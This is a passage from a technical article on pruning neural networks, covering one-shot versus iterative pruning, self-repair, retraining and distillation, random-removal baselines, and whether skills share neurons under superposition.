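The largest reduction, 82.77%, is calculated without the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. GPT-2 Small has about 85 million parameters outside those tables and 39 million in them, so the reduction for the whole model is closer to 57%.

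The tasks are also narrow, since in each one the model fills in a single token at the end of a fixed template. For the year task, the prompt is a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two digits above 32 count as correct. A model that passes this test may still be unable to write the rest of the sentence. Predicting every token of a Python file is a much broader task.

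How components are removed also matters. García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced each removed component with a constant, its average output over the examples. When they set outputs to zero instead, they could shrink the acronym model by only about 20% before accuracy collapsed. With such uniform prompts, a component's average output is probably close to its output on any one of them, so the constant preserves much of what the component contributes, though it would preserve less on varied text.

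### When two neurons back each other up

Suppose neurons x and y each output 1, and the next layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). The result is 1 if at least one neuron is on and 0 if both are off. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), the paper that introduced ACDC, uses this as an example of an "OR gate" and reports that ACDC and two other methods fail to find both of its inputs.

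We add a third neuron, z, that contributes 0.2 to the output, and set the target to 1.2. The loss is still half the squared error.

| Removed | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0 |
| x | 1.2 | 0 |
| y | 1.2 | 0 |
| z | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| x and y | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| x and z | 1.0 | 0.02 |

To remove two of the three neurons, one-shot pruning picks x and y because both have ablation scores of 0, and the loss rises to 0.5. Iterative pruning removes x, then recomputes the scores. With x gone, removing y would raise the loss by 0.5 and removing z would raise it by only 0.02, so iterative pruning removes z. The final loss is 0.02, the lowest possible with only one of these neurons left.

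This works only if the second round measures real ablations. After x is removed, the output is still exactly 1.2, so the slope of the loss is zero and every attribution score is 0, including y's. Real networks seldom fit their targets this perfectly, but re-scoring with gradients can miss a backup for the same reason.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that a test cannot recover every input to an OR gate by disabling parts of a working network. The reverse test starts with the parts disabled and restores them. Here, restoring either x or y lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0, so both get high scores. But the reverse test misses pairs of neurons that work only together, because restoring just one of them doesn't lower the loss.

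### When two contributions cancel

Suppose the output is the sum of three contributions, p = 3, q = −3 and r = 1, and the target is 1.

| Removed | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| p | −2 | 4.5 |
| q | 4 | 4.5 |
| r | 0 | 0.5 |
| p and q | 1 | 0 |
| q and r | 3 | 2 |
| p and r | −3 | 8 |

Removing p and q together adds no loss and leaves r, the only useful component. Greedy pruning removes r first, because r has the lowest score. Iterative pruning then measures again, finds that removing q now adds less loss than removing p, and ends with a loss of 2. Re-scoring can't fix this, because reaching the best set requires removing p or q first, and removing either one alone adds a lot of loss.

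The full table of second derivatives, which Hassibi and Stork used in 1992, contains the missing information because it has an entry for each pair. The entry for p and q is 1, so the predicted increase in loss from removing both is 4.5 + 4.5 + (1 × −3 × 3) = 0, which is correct. The table doesn't help in the backup example, because the ReLU is flat around the intact network and so every entry involving x or y is 0.

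Even where the table helps, an algorithm has to search it for good combinations. The MLP neurons of Llama-3.2-1B form about 8.6 billion pairs, and the effects of three or more neurons may also cancel as a group. Methods that optimise the whole set at once, covered later, are meant to avoid this search.

Cancellation is less of a problem when one component's output depends on the other's. If q computes its output as minus p, ablating p also sets q's output to zero. The total doesn't change, so p has an ablation score of 0 and pruning removes it early. It can then remove q, which no longer contributes anything. Iterative pruning gets stuck on a cancelling pair only when the two contributions persist independently of each other.

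### Self-repair in language models

Language models contain some components that compensate when others are removed, and some that work against the model's preferred answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled the layers of a seven-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model one at a time while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's preferred answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's score, also lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

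This kind of compensation is called self-repair, and it makes important components look less important than they are. McGrath and colleagues caution that ranking components by the effect of ablating them does not fully reflect how the intact network works. The ranking is still informative, since the repair is usually incomplete. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, testing on the full range of training text instead of one narrow task. They describe it as imperfect and noisy.

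GPT-2 Small closely matches the x-and-y example when it has to name a recipient. Three attention heads help write the correct name, and eight others are known backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, which is 2.57 before any heads are removed. Removing the three main heads changes it by only 0.28. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

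Gong and colleagues also tested whether scores could pick out the eight backups, using a measure on which random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Ordinary ablation scores got 0.603, and the best of the gradient-based scores from the intact model got 0.665. Scoring each head by how much its ablation effect grew after the three main heads were removed reached 0.941. They also prove that if a backup is completely dormant, no score based on that component alone in the intact model can reliably tell it from a useless one.

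Their method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and someone pruning for a new task usually doesn't know them. Iterative pruning makes a similar comparison without that knowledge, but only for the components it has already removed.

Heavy pruning can also remove the components that carry out the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing half of the eligible attention heads from models of several sizes. When the removed heads included many that retrieve information from earlier text, the rest of the model still made up for some of the damage, though less in larger models. When the heads were chosen at random, repair averaged around zero. An ablation score measured with the rest of the model intact may therefore reflect repair that is no longer available at 50% sparsity.

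Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing switches on when a component fails. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model account for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then gradually weakened the signal from these core neurons and tracked 81 later units (neurons and similar parts) that the core can influence. Of these, 52 behaved as "counterweights", which oppose the core's signal in the intact model and whose effect changes in proportion as that signal weakens.

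Ahmad and colleagues selected units for their connection to words such as "true" and "false" and studied only one task, so the share of counterweights they found may not be typical. If they are right, most of what looks like backup is closer to the case where q computes its output from p. That would be mildly encouraging for iterative pruning, which can handle that case. One-shot pruning would still have a problem, because a component's score depends on which others are present.

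### How much the ranking shifts during pruning

Salim and colleagues measured this dependence. They scored the heads and neurons of Llama models, pruned the models in one shot to sparsities from 10% to 50%, and scored the remaining heads and neurons again on the same examples. They then compared the old and new rankings, where a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.95 to 0.98 at 10% sparsity and 0.69 to 0.77 at 50%.

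The components at the top and bottom of the ranking mostly stayed there, and those in the middle moved most. This suggests that the first cuts are fairly safe and that the order becomes less reliable as pruning moves up the list. Salim and colleagues think this shuffling could explain why iterative pruning preserves performance better, but they pruned only in one shot and did not test the explanation.

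The figures may also understate the problem, because only components that survive pruning can be scored a second time. In the x-and-y example, one-shot pruning deletes both neurons, and measuring z later would not reveal the mistake. The survivors' two scores can correlate highly even if pruning has removed both a component and its backup.

These errors are a reason to take seriously the caveat from Michaud and colleagues that more sophisticated pruning might be better at keeping some skills while removing others. In their Llama experiments, they ranked components only once, by attribution score, and removed up to 95% of the MLP neurons, so the errors could affect many of the choices. But better selection can only help if a good set exists, and there may be none if Python and an unwanted skill rely on the same neurons.

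## Retraining after pruning, compared with distillation and random removal

People who prune heavily nearly always retrain the network afterwards, because retraining can partly make up for a poor choice of components. Michaud and colleagues found that retraining could bring a pruned Llama back to its original loss on Python with less data than training a small model from scratch. They also found that removing components at random and then retraining gave almost the same result, so it is unclear how much the attribution scores help when the network is retrained.

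### How recovery training and distillation work

Recovery training is ordinary training that starts from the pruned network. It updates the surviving weights, usually on examples from the target task, while the removed components stay removed. The training program can delete the pruned components from the matrices, or keep them as zeros and block every update to them. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark's *Narrow AI*, the repository that holds their trained models, describes the second approach for Llama. It gives a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) one tenth of the rate for new networks. Smaller changes make sense because the surviving weights are already useful and large changes could ruin them.

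Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. An ordinary label gives only the right answer, while the teacher's probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

Suppose the teacher's raw scores for three possible answers are 10, 5 and 0. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 99.3%, 0.7% and less than 0.01%. The last two are too small to teach the student much. Distillation therefore first divides the scores by a number called the temperature, T:

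| Temperature | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | <0.01% |
| 2 | 91.8% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 41.9% | 32.6% | 25.4% |

Training then minimises the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

distillation loss = Σ p × log(p / q), summed over the possible answers

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. The loss is zero when p and q match everywhere. Michaud and colleagues used a temperature of 20 for handwritten digits and 2 for language models.

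Recovery training starts from the pruned network and can use distillation to train it to match the unpruned one. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of combining the two on models that answer questions about images. The best one trained the pruned model on the correct answers and penalised differences between its internal activations and the original's. With only 5% of the original training data, the pruned models kept over 95% of their original performance.

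### Even digits

Michaud and colleagues first compared the methods on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their large network had two layers of 1,200 neurons each and classified 98.7% of the test images correctly. The target task was to classify only the even digits.

The researchers tried four ways of getting a small network for this task: training it from random weights, distilling it from the large network, pruning the large network by attribution score and then retraining it, and pruning during training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. Each method had to reach 97% accuracy on test images, and the researchers recorded how many neurons and training examples it needed, averaged over ten runs.

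Both pruning methods beat distillation and training from scratch, especially for networks with more neurons. The other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, about 1% of the original 2,400, but aggressive pruning consistently could. Networks that small can therefore do the task, but training them from random weights often fails to find weights that work.

### Python code

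The second comparison used Llama-3.2-1B, with next-token prediction on Python files as the target task. Michaud and colleagues removed both MLP neurons and residual dimensions, in six combinations. Each MLP weight connects one neuron to one residual dimension, so it survives only if both do. The last column of this table follows from that:

| Neurons removed | Residual dimensions removed | MLP weights left |
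|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% |

They retrained these models on Python for 20,000 steps. For comparison, they trained new networks of nine sizes, from about 23 million to 1.6 billion parameters. This training lasted 100,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens. They also distilled new networks from Llama-3.1-8B. For a given network size and amount of Python data, pruning and retraining reached a much lower loss than either alternative.

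They call this finding tentative, and the comparison is biased towards pruning because the distilled networks started from random weights, while the pruned ones started from weights that Meta had already trained on an enormous amount of text. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distillation can improve substantially if the student is pretrained first, but they didn't try it. They also cite Llama 3.2 as an example of distillation after pruning. The experiment shows the value of a good starting point, but provides little evidence on whether imitating a teacher is better or worse than learning from the text directly.

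They also did not tune the training settings for each model size, and used one learning rate for new networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 70. They expect that all their language models could do better. Better settings could change the size of pruning's lead.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, ran a more careful comparison of pruning with training from scratch, though for general text instead of a single task. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of it, and retrained the rest on 50 billion more. They compared the result with new networks of the same shape, and chose a suitable learning rate for every run. One set of new networks got only the 50 billion tokens, and the other got all 250 billion. The figures are average accuracy on eight tests:

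| What the pruning removed | New network, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | New network, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Neurons and residual dimensions (Minitron) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Neurons and attention heads (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Neurons and residual dimensions (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Single weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

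With equal retraining data, the pruned network always outperformed the new network. When the new network also trained on the data used for the large model, it outperformed networks pruned with either Minitron method and came within about 1.5 points of those pruned with the other methods. The advantage of pruning also shrank as the researchers removed more of the model, and it had nearly disappeared once they had removed 81%.

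This fits the Python result if pruning mainly gives the smaller network a head start. Pruning helps most when a large model such as Llama is already available and there is little data or compute for further training. Someone with plenty of data and compute may do as well without pruning, at least on tasks that a small network can learn from scratch.

### Random removal as a baseline

The strongest challenge to greedy pruning comes from a control experiment. Michaud and colleagues removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B, choosing either the components with the lowest attribution scores or random ones. They then retrained both pruned models on Python.

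The attribution-pruned model started out better at predicting Python than the randomly pruned one, but retraining practically closed the gap. The attribution-pruned model first matched the original model's loss of about 1.3 at step 5,365, when the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301. Using attribution scores therefore saved some retraining at most.

This is a single comparison at a fairly mild setting, which leaves 40% of the MLP weights. Five of the six models in the main comparison kept 10% or less, and the *Narrow AI* repository lists random pruning only at the milder setting. Random removal might fall behind in heavier cuts, where there is less left to retrain. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that three scoring methods performed about equally at low compression, but with 80% of the computation removed, the accuracy gap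 between them reached about 15.7% on a test of grammatical judgement.

Still, random removal also worked surprisingly well for Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a separate team from the one behind *Small LLMs*. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, they found it an effective way to prune language models, particularly when removing a small share. Grouping neurons at random and combining this with pruning by activation size worked about as well as gradient-based scoring and was up to 50 times faster. The instructions for their code go from pruning the MLP layers to testing the model without retraining, so retraining is probably not the only reason random choices can work.

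Gradients may also be a poor guide to how much to remove from each layer. *PALS* (2026) found that, in one-shot pruning, setting these amounts using gradient-based scores worked worse than setting them at random.

Santacroce, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters In The Structured Pruning of Generative Language Models?*, tested random removal at much higher sparsity. They gradually removed MLP neurons while fine-tuning small GPT-type models on tasks that included turning questions into database queries. One of their scores, movement, multiplies each weight by its gradient and sums the products over training. This is close to an attribution score that is updated throughout training.

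Santacroce and colleagues pruned GPT-Neo-125M to 10% of its neurons. Accuracy was 64.2% when they pruned by movement score and 62.3% when they removed neurons at random, compared with 65.9% for the unpruned model. When they added distillation from the unpruned model to the retraining, the two methods scored 65.2% and 64.6%, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.9 points to 0.6.

### Why the choice might stop mattering

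Michaud and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that skills are spread widely across the network. They found no separate set of "Python" neurons, or at least none they could identify with attribution scores. The experiment measured only the loss after each kind of cut, not how skills are distributed. The interpretation fits their switch task, where the two families of skills often shared neurons.

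But random removal did more damage than attribution pruning at the start, which wouldn't happen if the Python skill were spread evenly over all components. Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam also found clear differences between neurons in models specialised for mathematics and code. Removing neurons at random always hurt more than removing those least specific to the task. They made this comparison before retraining, so the difference could still shrink afterwards.

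The attribution scores for residual dimensions were poor, so the choice of which ones to remove was close to random in both versions. This could explain part of Michaud and colleagues' result, but not all of it, because the scores for neurons were fairly good and the initial advantage still disappeared. Repeating the comparison with only neurons removed would show how much the residual dimensions matter.

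A third possibility is that retraining rebuilds the task from whatever is left. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, each of which is independently +1 or −1. Neurons u and v both output A, and neuron w outputs B. The network's output is u + v + ½w, which is exactly the target, and the loss is half the squared error. (These neurons have no activation function, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

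| Removed | Loss before retraining | After retraining outgoing weights only | After retraining all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| u or v | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

Greedy pruning removes w because that does the least immediate damage. But if retraining can change only the outgoing weights, w is the worst neuron to remove, because no other neuron carries information about B. Losing u would be easier to fix, since doubling the outgoing weight of its copy, v, makes up for it. If retraining can change all the weights, one of the two copies can learn to carry the information about B instead, so it doesn't matter which neuron is removed.

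An ablation score measures the damage before retraining, but someone who plans to retrain cares about the damage that remains afterwards. Santacroce and colleagues similarly distinguish how sensitive the output is to a neuron from how unique that neuron is. Their score also discourages keeping neurons with similar outputs. On the database task, with distillation and 10% of neurons left, pruning with it reached 65.7%, half a point more than movement alone.

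Two other results support the view that many choices of what to prune are interchangeable once the remaining weights can adapt. *DRPruning* (2024) learned which parts of Llama 2 to keep, and different random seeds led to very different selections with no significant difference in perplexity. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) pruned individual weights, then retrained one block at a time to reproduce the original block's outputs. After this retraining, the differences between simple and sophisticated pruning scores shrank as models got larger. Wagner and colleagues suggest that sophisticated scores seem better partly because they make up for missing or weak retraining.

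Rebuilding seems the most likely main reason for the tie on Python, but this is an inference, and it overlaps with the idea that skills are widespread. By step 5,365, the randomly pruned model had received only about a twentieth of the training that Michaud and colleagues gave new networks, so it can't have learned Python from nothing. Much of what it needed must have survived pruning, spread across the remaining components or duplicated in them. The tie is only on Python, and the two versions may have lost different amounts of the original model's other abilities.

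### What retraining has failed to restore

Next-token loss is an incomplete measure of recovery, because a pruned model can predict text fairly well and still fail to give a usable answer. When Salim and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B to increasing sparsity, instruction following collapsed first. The model's score on a test of this skill had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41 at 30% sparsity. Knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly, with over half the original accuracy left at 50% sparsity, and language modelling declined last.

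They also found that the best data for scoring components differed from the best data for retraining. Retraining on general instructions and answers restored more performance than retraining on arithmetic problems, even when the test was arithmetic, though the gains were small and each run used only about 1.5 million tokens. *PASER* (2025) reports that retraining on a full set of instructions can recover less performance than retraining on a selected part, because some examples are irrelevant or conflict with one another.

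Broad retraining data may restore the target task better, but it could also bring back skills that the pruning was meant to remove, which is a problem for anyone who wants a narrow model.

Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam show how unevenly damage can heal. After pruning, they retrained with LoRA, a cheap method that trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights alone. These are the scores of their two coding models with about 35% of the MLP neurons removed:

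| Model size | Before pruning | After pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 85.4% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 62.8% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Some of the damage came from the model failing to stop writing and instead repeating itself or producing nonsense. In the smaller model, pruning raised the rate of these failures from zero to 92%, and retraining lowered it to 1.5%. Retraining taught the model to finish its answers, but many were still wrong, and it regained only about half of its original coding score.

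Tasks that require several steps of written reasoning seem especially hard to restore. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the unpruned versions. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out the answer.

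They then made recovery easier by retraining all the weights on the same kind of arithmetic word problems used for testing. Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, added little in their other tests.

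The models also lost abilities that don't depend on writing long answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers and tested the models on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Removing a layer near the middle of Llama caused large drops in accuracy. Removing certain layers also caused many more unmatched parentheses in code.

A much longer retraining run may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested Minitron, a version of Llama that had half its layers removed and was then retrained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. After some further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9% of the arithmetic problems, about half the original model's score. They treat this result as suggestive because Minitron's makers used different methods, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

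These limits may be less severe for the neuron pruning that Michaud and colleagues used. Removing a layer removes a whole step of the computation, while removing neurons narrows each step. Huang and colleagues found that removing layers harmed complex reasoning more than removing attention heads and neurons did.

Better repair methods may also help. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of attention heads before and after pruning, then added a fixed correction to the most important heads. In a LLaMA model with half its weights removed, this restored accuracy on yes-or-no questions better than LoRA did. Some of the damage from pruning is apparently a constant shift in the heads' outputs, which a correction can undo without relearning the task.

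The only evidence that the pruned versions of Llama-3.2-1B recovered is their loss on Python files. Michaud and colleagues did not report whether the retrained models could write working programs, or whether the versions pruned by attribution and at random would do so equally well.

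## Why wanted and unwanted skills share components

Pruning can separate two skills only if they depend on at least partly different components. Michaud and colleagues tested whether skills do, using their switch task in networks small enough to check neuron by neuron. In many of these networks, the wanted and unwanted skills shared neurons. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, since several studies from late 2026 found that most neurons in those models have a single readable meaning. But a neuron with one meaning can still be necessary for several skills.

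### The parity task

The switch task's full name is compositional multitask sparse parity. A short version uses 12-bit strings, such as 101 110 010 111.

The first three bits are switches, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Switch 0 points to 110, switch 1 to 010 and switch 2 to 111. Switches 0 and 2 are on here, and their bits contain five ones, an odd number, so the answer is 1. If only switch 0 were on, there would be two ones, an even number, and the answer would be 0.

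Michaud and colleagues name each task by its active switches, so {0} is a simple task and {0,1,2} is a composite one.

Parity is hard to learn because flipping any relevant bit flips the answer, so a network that uses 15 of 16 relevant bits does no better than guessing. The training signal therefore gives very little indication of which weights to change. This is why networks learned the four-switch composite task only when their training included the simple tasks.

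Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities and the second combines them, which is only a four-bit problem. As expected from this explanation, networks with a single hidden layer took longer to learn the composite task, and fewer of them learned it (19 of 40, compared with 27 of 40 with two layers). Widening the single layer from 128 to 361 neurons, to match the number of weights in the deeper network, didn't help (16 of 40).

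### Keeping {0,1,2} and losing {3,4,5}

To test pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on eight tasks: one simple task for each of six switches, and the composites {0,1,2} and {3,4,5}. They then pruned and retrained the networks to keep {0,1,2} and lose {3,4,5}. Brief training on {3,4,5} afterwards often restored some of that skill, so parts of its mechanism must have survived.

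Some neurons had high ablation scores on most of the eight tasks, including tasks from both families. This suggests that removing such a neuron would damage the target skill, so greedy pruning keeps it, along with whatever it does for the other family.

When Michaud and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds at each of five network widths, the amount of sharing varied. In some networks, the families shared so little that pruning for one reliably removed the other. The task therefore doesn't force the two families to share neurons. Ordinary training doesn't encourage the network to keep them separate, but a later section covers a penalty that does.

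### A shared step in a network built by hand

Sharing neurons between two tasks can minimize the number a network needs. The network below does all eight tasks with 21 neurons. It shows what a neuron with high scores for both families might be doing, although training doesn't find this network.

Let b be the number of ones among a switch's three bits. Three first-layer neurons compute ReLU(b), ReLU(b − 1) and ReLU(b − 2). Combining them with weights of 1, −2 and 2 gives the parity:

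| b | ReLU(b) | ReLU(b − 1) | ReLU(b − 2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The biases can be low enough that these neurons output zero unless their switch is on. Six switches need 18 such neurons. The second layer can combine the results in the same way. If s is the number of active switches with odd parity, three neurons compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 1) and ReLU(s − 2), and the same weights give the final answer. The two families are never active together, so s never exceeds 3 and both families can use these three neurons.

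Each of the three shared neurons has a high ablation score on both composite tasks, but greedy pruning still works perfectly here. The nine first-layer neurons for switches 3, 4 and 5 always output 0 on examples of {0,1,2}, so their scores are 0 and pruning removes them first. Without them, the network outputs 0 for every example of {3,4,5}, which is correct only half the time.

Two skills can share components and still be separable, as long as the unwanted one also needs something the target doesn't. The shared part that remains gives later retraining a head start, because the network doesn't have to relearn how to combine the three parities. In the trained networks, {3,4,5} partly returned after brief training on composite examples alone, so some of the first step for that family had probably survived too.

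In the 21-neuron network, every neuron used for the simple task {0} is also needed for the composite task {0,1,2}. Pruning therefore cannot remove {0} while keeping {0,1,2}, though it can easily remove {0,1,2} while keeping {0}. If language models build advanced skills from simpler ones in the same way, better pruning cannot remove a skill that the target task requires.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

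Interpretability researchers had met a related problem before anyone tried to extract single skills. They found that some neurons, which they called polysemantic, respond to several apparently unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes one in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Michaud and colleagues mention several possible explanations, one of which is that nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a particular component. For example, a layer could write a signal to one dimension of the residual stream or spread it evenly over two, and the model would work the same as long as later layers read the signal accordingly. There is then no reason to expect a skill to line up with single dimensions of the stream, and removing dimensions one at a time is likely to damage many skills slightly. Neurons are different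 because the activation function acts on each one separately, so there is some reason to expect the model to use them individually.

Another explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is French") than it has neurons. It can do so by representing each feature as a direction, meaning a combination of neurons, and letting these directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the idea, gives an example in which two neurons store five concepts. An example with three concepts is enough to show the problem for pruning.

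Suppose feature A turns on neuron 1, feature B turns on neuron 2, and feature C turns on both. If the two outputs are n₁ and n₂, the next layer can tell the features apart like this:

- A = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)
- B = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)
- C = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

With only A present, the outputs are 1 and 0, so the first formula gives 1 and the others give 0. The scheme fails when A and B occur together, because the network then treats them as C. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens in about 1 in 10,000 inputs, which may be an acceptable error rate for storing a third feature.

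Removing either neuron causes a different kind of failure:

| Feature present | Intact network reads | Without neuron 1 | Without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | nothing | A |
| B | B | B | nothing |
| C | C | B | A |

If C is unwanted, removing neuron 1 also removes A, and removing neuron 2 also removes B. In both cases the network still responds to C but misclassifies it as the remaining feature. If only C is wanted, both neurons must stay, so A and B remain too. Pruning comes closest to working when only A is wanted, because neuron 2 can be removed, but the network then classifies C as A.

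The clean way to remove C is to delete the weights in the third formula, which removes a direction but keeps both neurons. A better ranking of the two neurons wouldn't achieve this. In a real network, though, the neurons that read that direction may themselves be in superposition.

### The case that neurons are already readable

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata (October 2026), argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the early evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

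Almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of the mix of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

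For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata treats the positive and negative outputs of each neuron as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many responses that look unrelated seem to be offshoots of a single job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

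Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal workings.

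Counting poles also overstates how cleanly pruning neurons can separate skills. A neuron's two poles can each have one clear job, but the jobs can differ, and deleting the neuron removes both. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one job at each pole. The true effect may be smaller because some neurons effectively use only one pole.

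Other work is consistent with the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as features learned by a separate network. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

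Other evidence suggests that neurons are not the right unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that individual neurons describe AlexNet, an image network from 2012, less completely and less understandably than combinations of neurons do. AlexNet is older than Inception v1, so if Cammarata is right about early architectures, the result may not apply to current models. On balance, the 2026 studies are fairly strong evidence that arbitrary mixing of concepts is less common in language models than researchers used to think.

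### Few neurons per token, many per task

Readable neurons would be most useful for pruning if each task also used only a few of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, seems at first to show this. In a mixture-of-experts Qwen model, setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.

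The selection changes with each token, so the other 92.2% of the neurons can't necessarily be deleted. If each token needed a random 7.8% of the neurons, 50 tokens would together need about 98% of them, but if every token of Python needed the same 7.8%, pruning could remove the rest. Real tasks must fall somewhere in between, and the experiment wasn't designed to find out where.

The result isn't typical of all models either. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post by inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. So a bigger model may use a smaller share of its neurons for each token and still leave more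 neurons to inspect or separate.

Both studies average the loss over general text. A small rise in that average could hide a large rise on one skill, and the loss on that skill is what matters when someone wants to keep or remove it.

### Locating what fine-tuning adds

Another way to look for a skill is to compare a model before and after it learns the skill. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open language model, separately on school arithmetic, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and biomedical questions. Asiaee then ran the original model with the fine-tuned model's activations copied in at a few components, and measured how much of the improvement in loss on the reference answers this restored.

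| Training data | Recovered with 5 components | Recovered with 16 components | Share of improvement from learning to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 34% | 69% | 6% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 93% | 98% | 89% |
| Biomedical questions | 103% | 102% | about 62% |

(Figures above 100% mean that the patched model scored slightly better than the fine-tuned one.)

Recovering over 90% with five of the model's 408 components of the kind that Asiaee used is not strong evidence that skills are localised, because those five largely held an answer format. The last column shows that most of the improvement on the two question-answering sets came from learning to end the answer in the right place. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed around chance, and the biomedical model answered "yes" 99.7% of the time. Arithmetic is the only case where learning where to stop mattered little,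 and it was much more spread out, though the fine-tuned model still solved only 3.5% of the problems.

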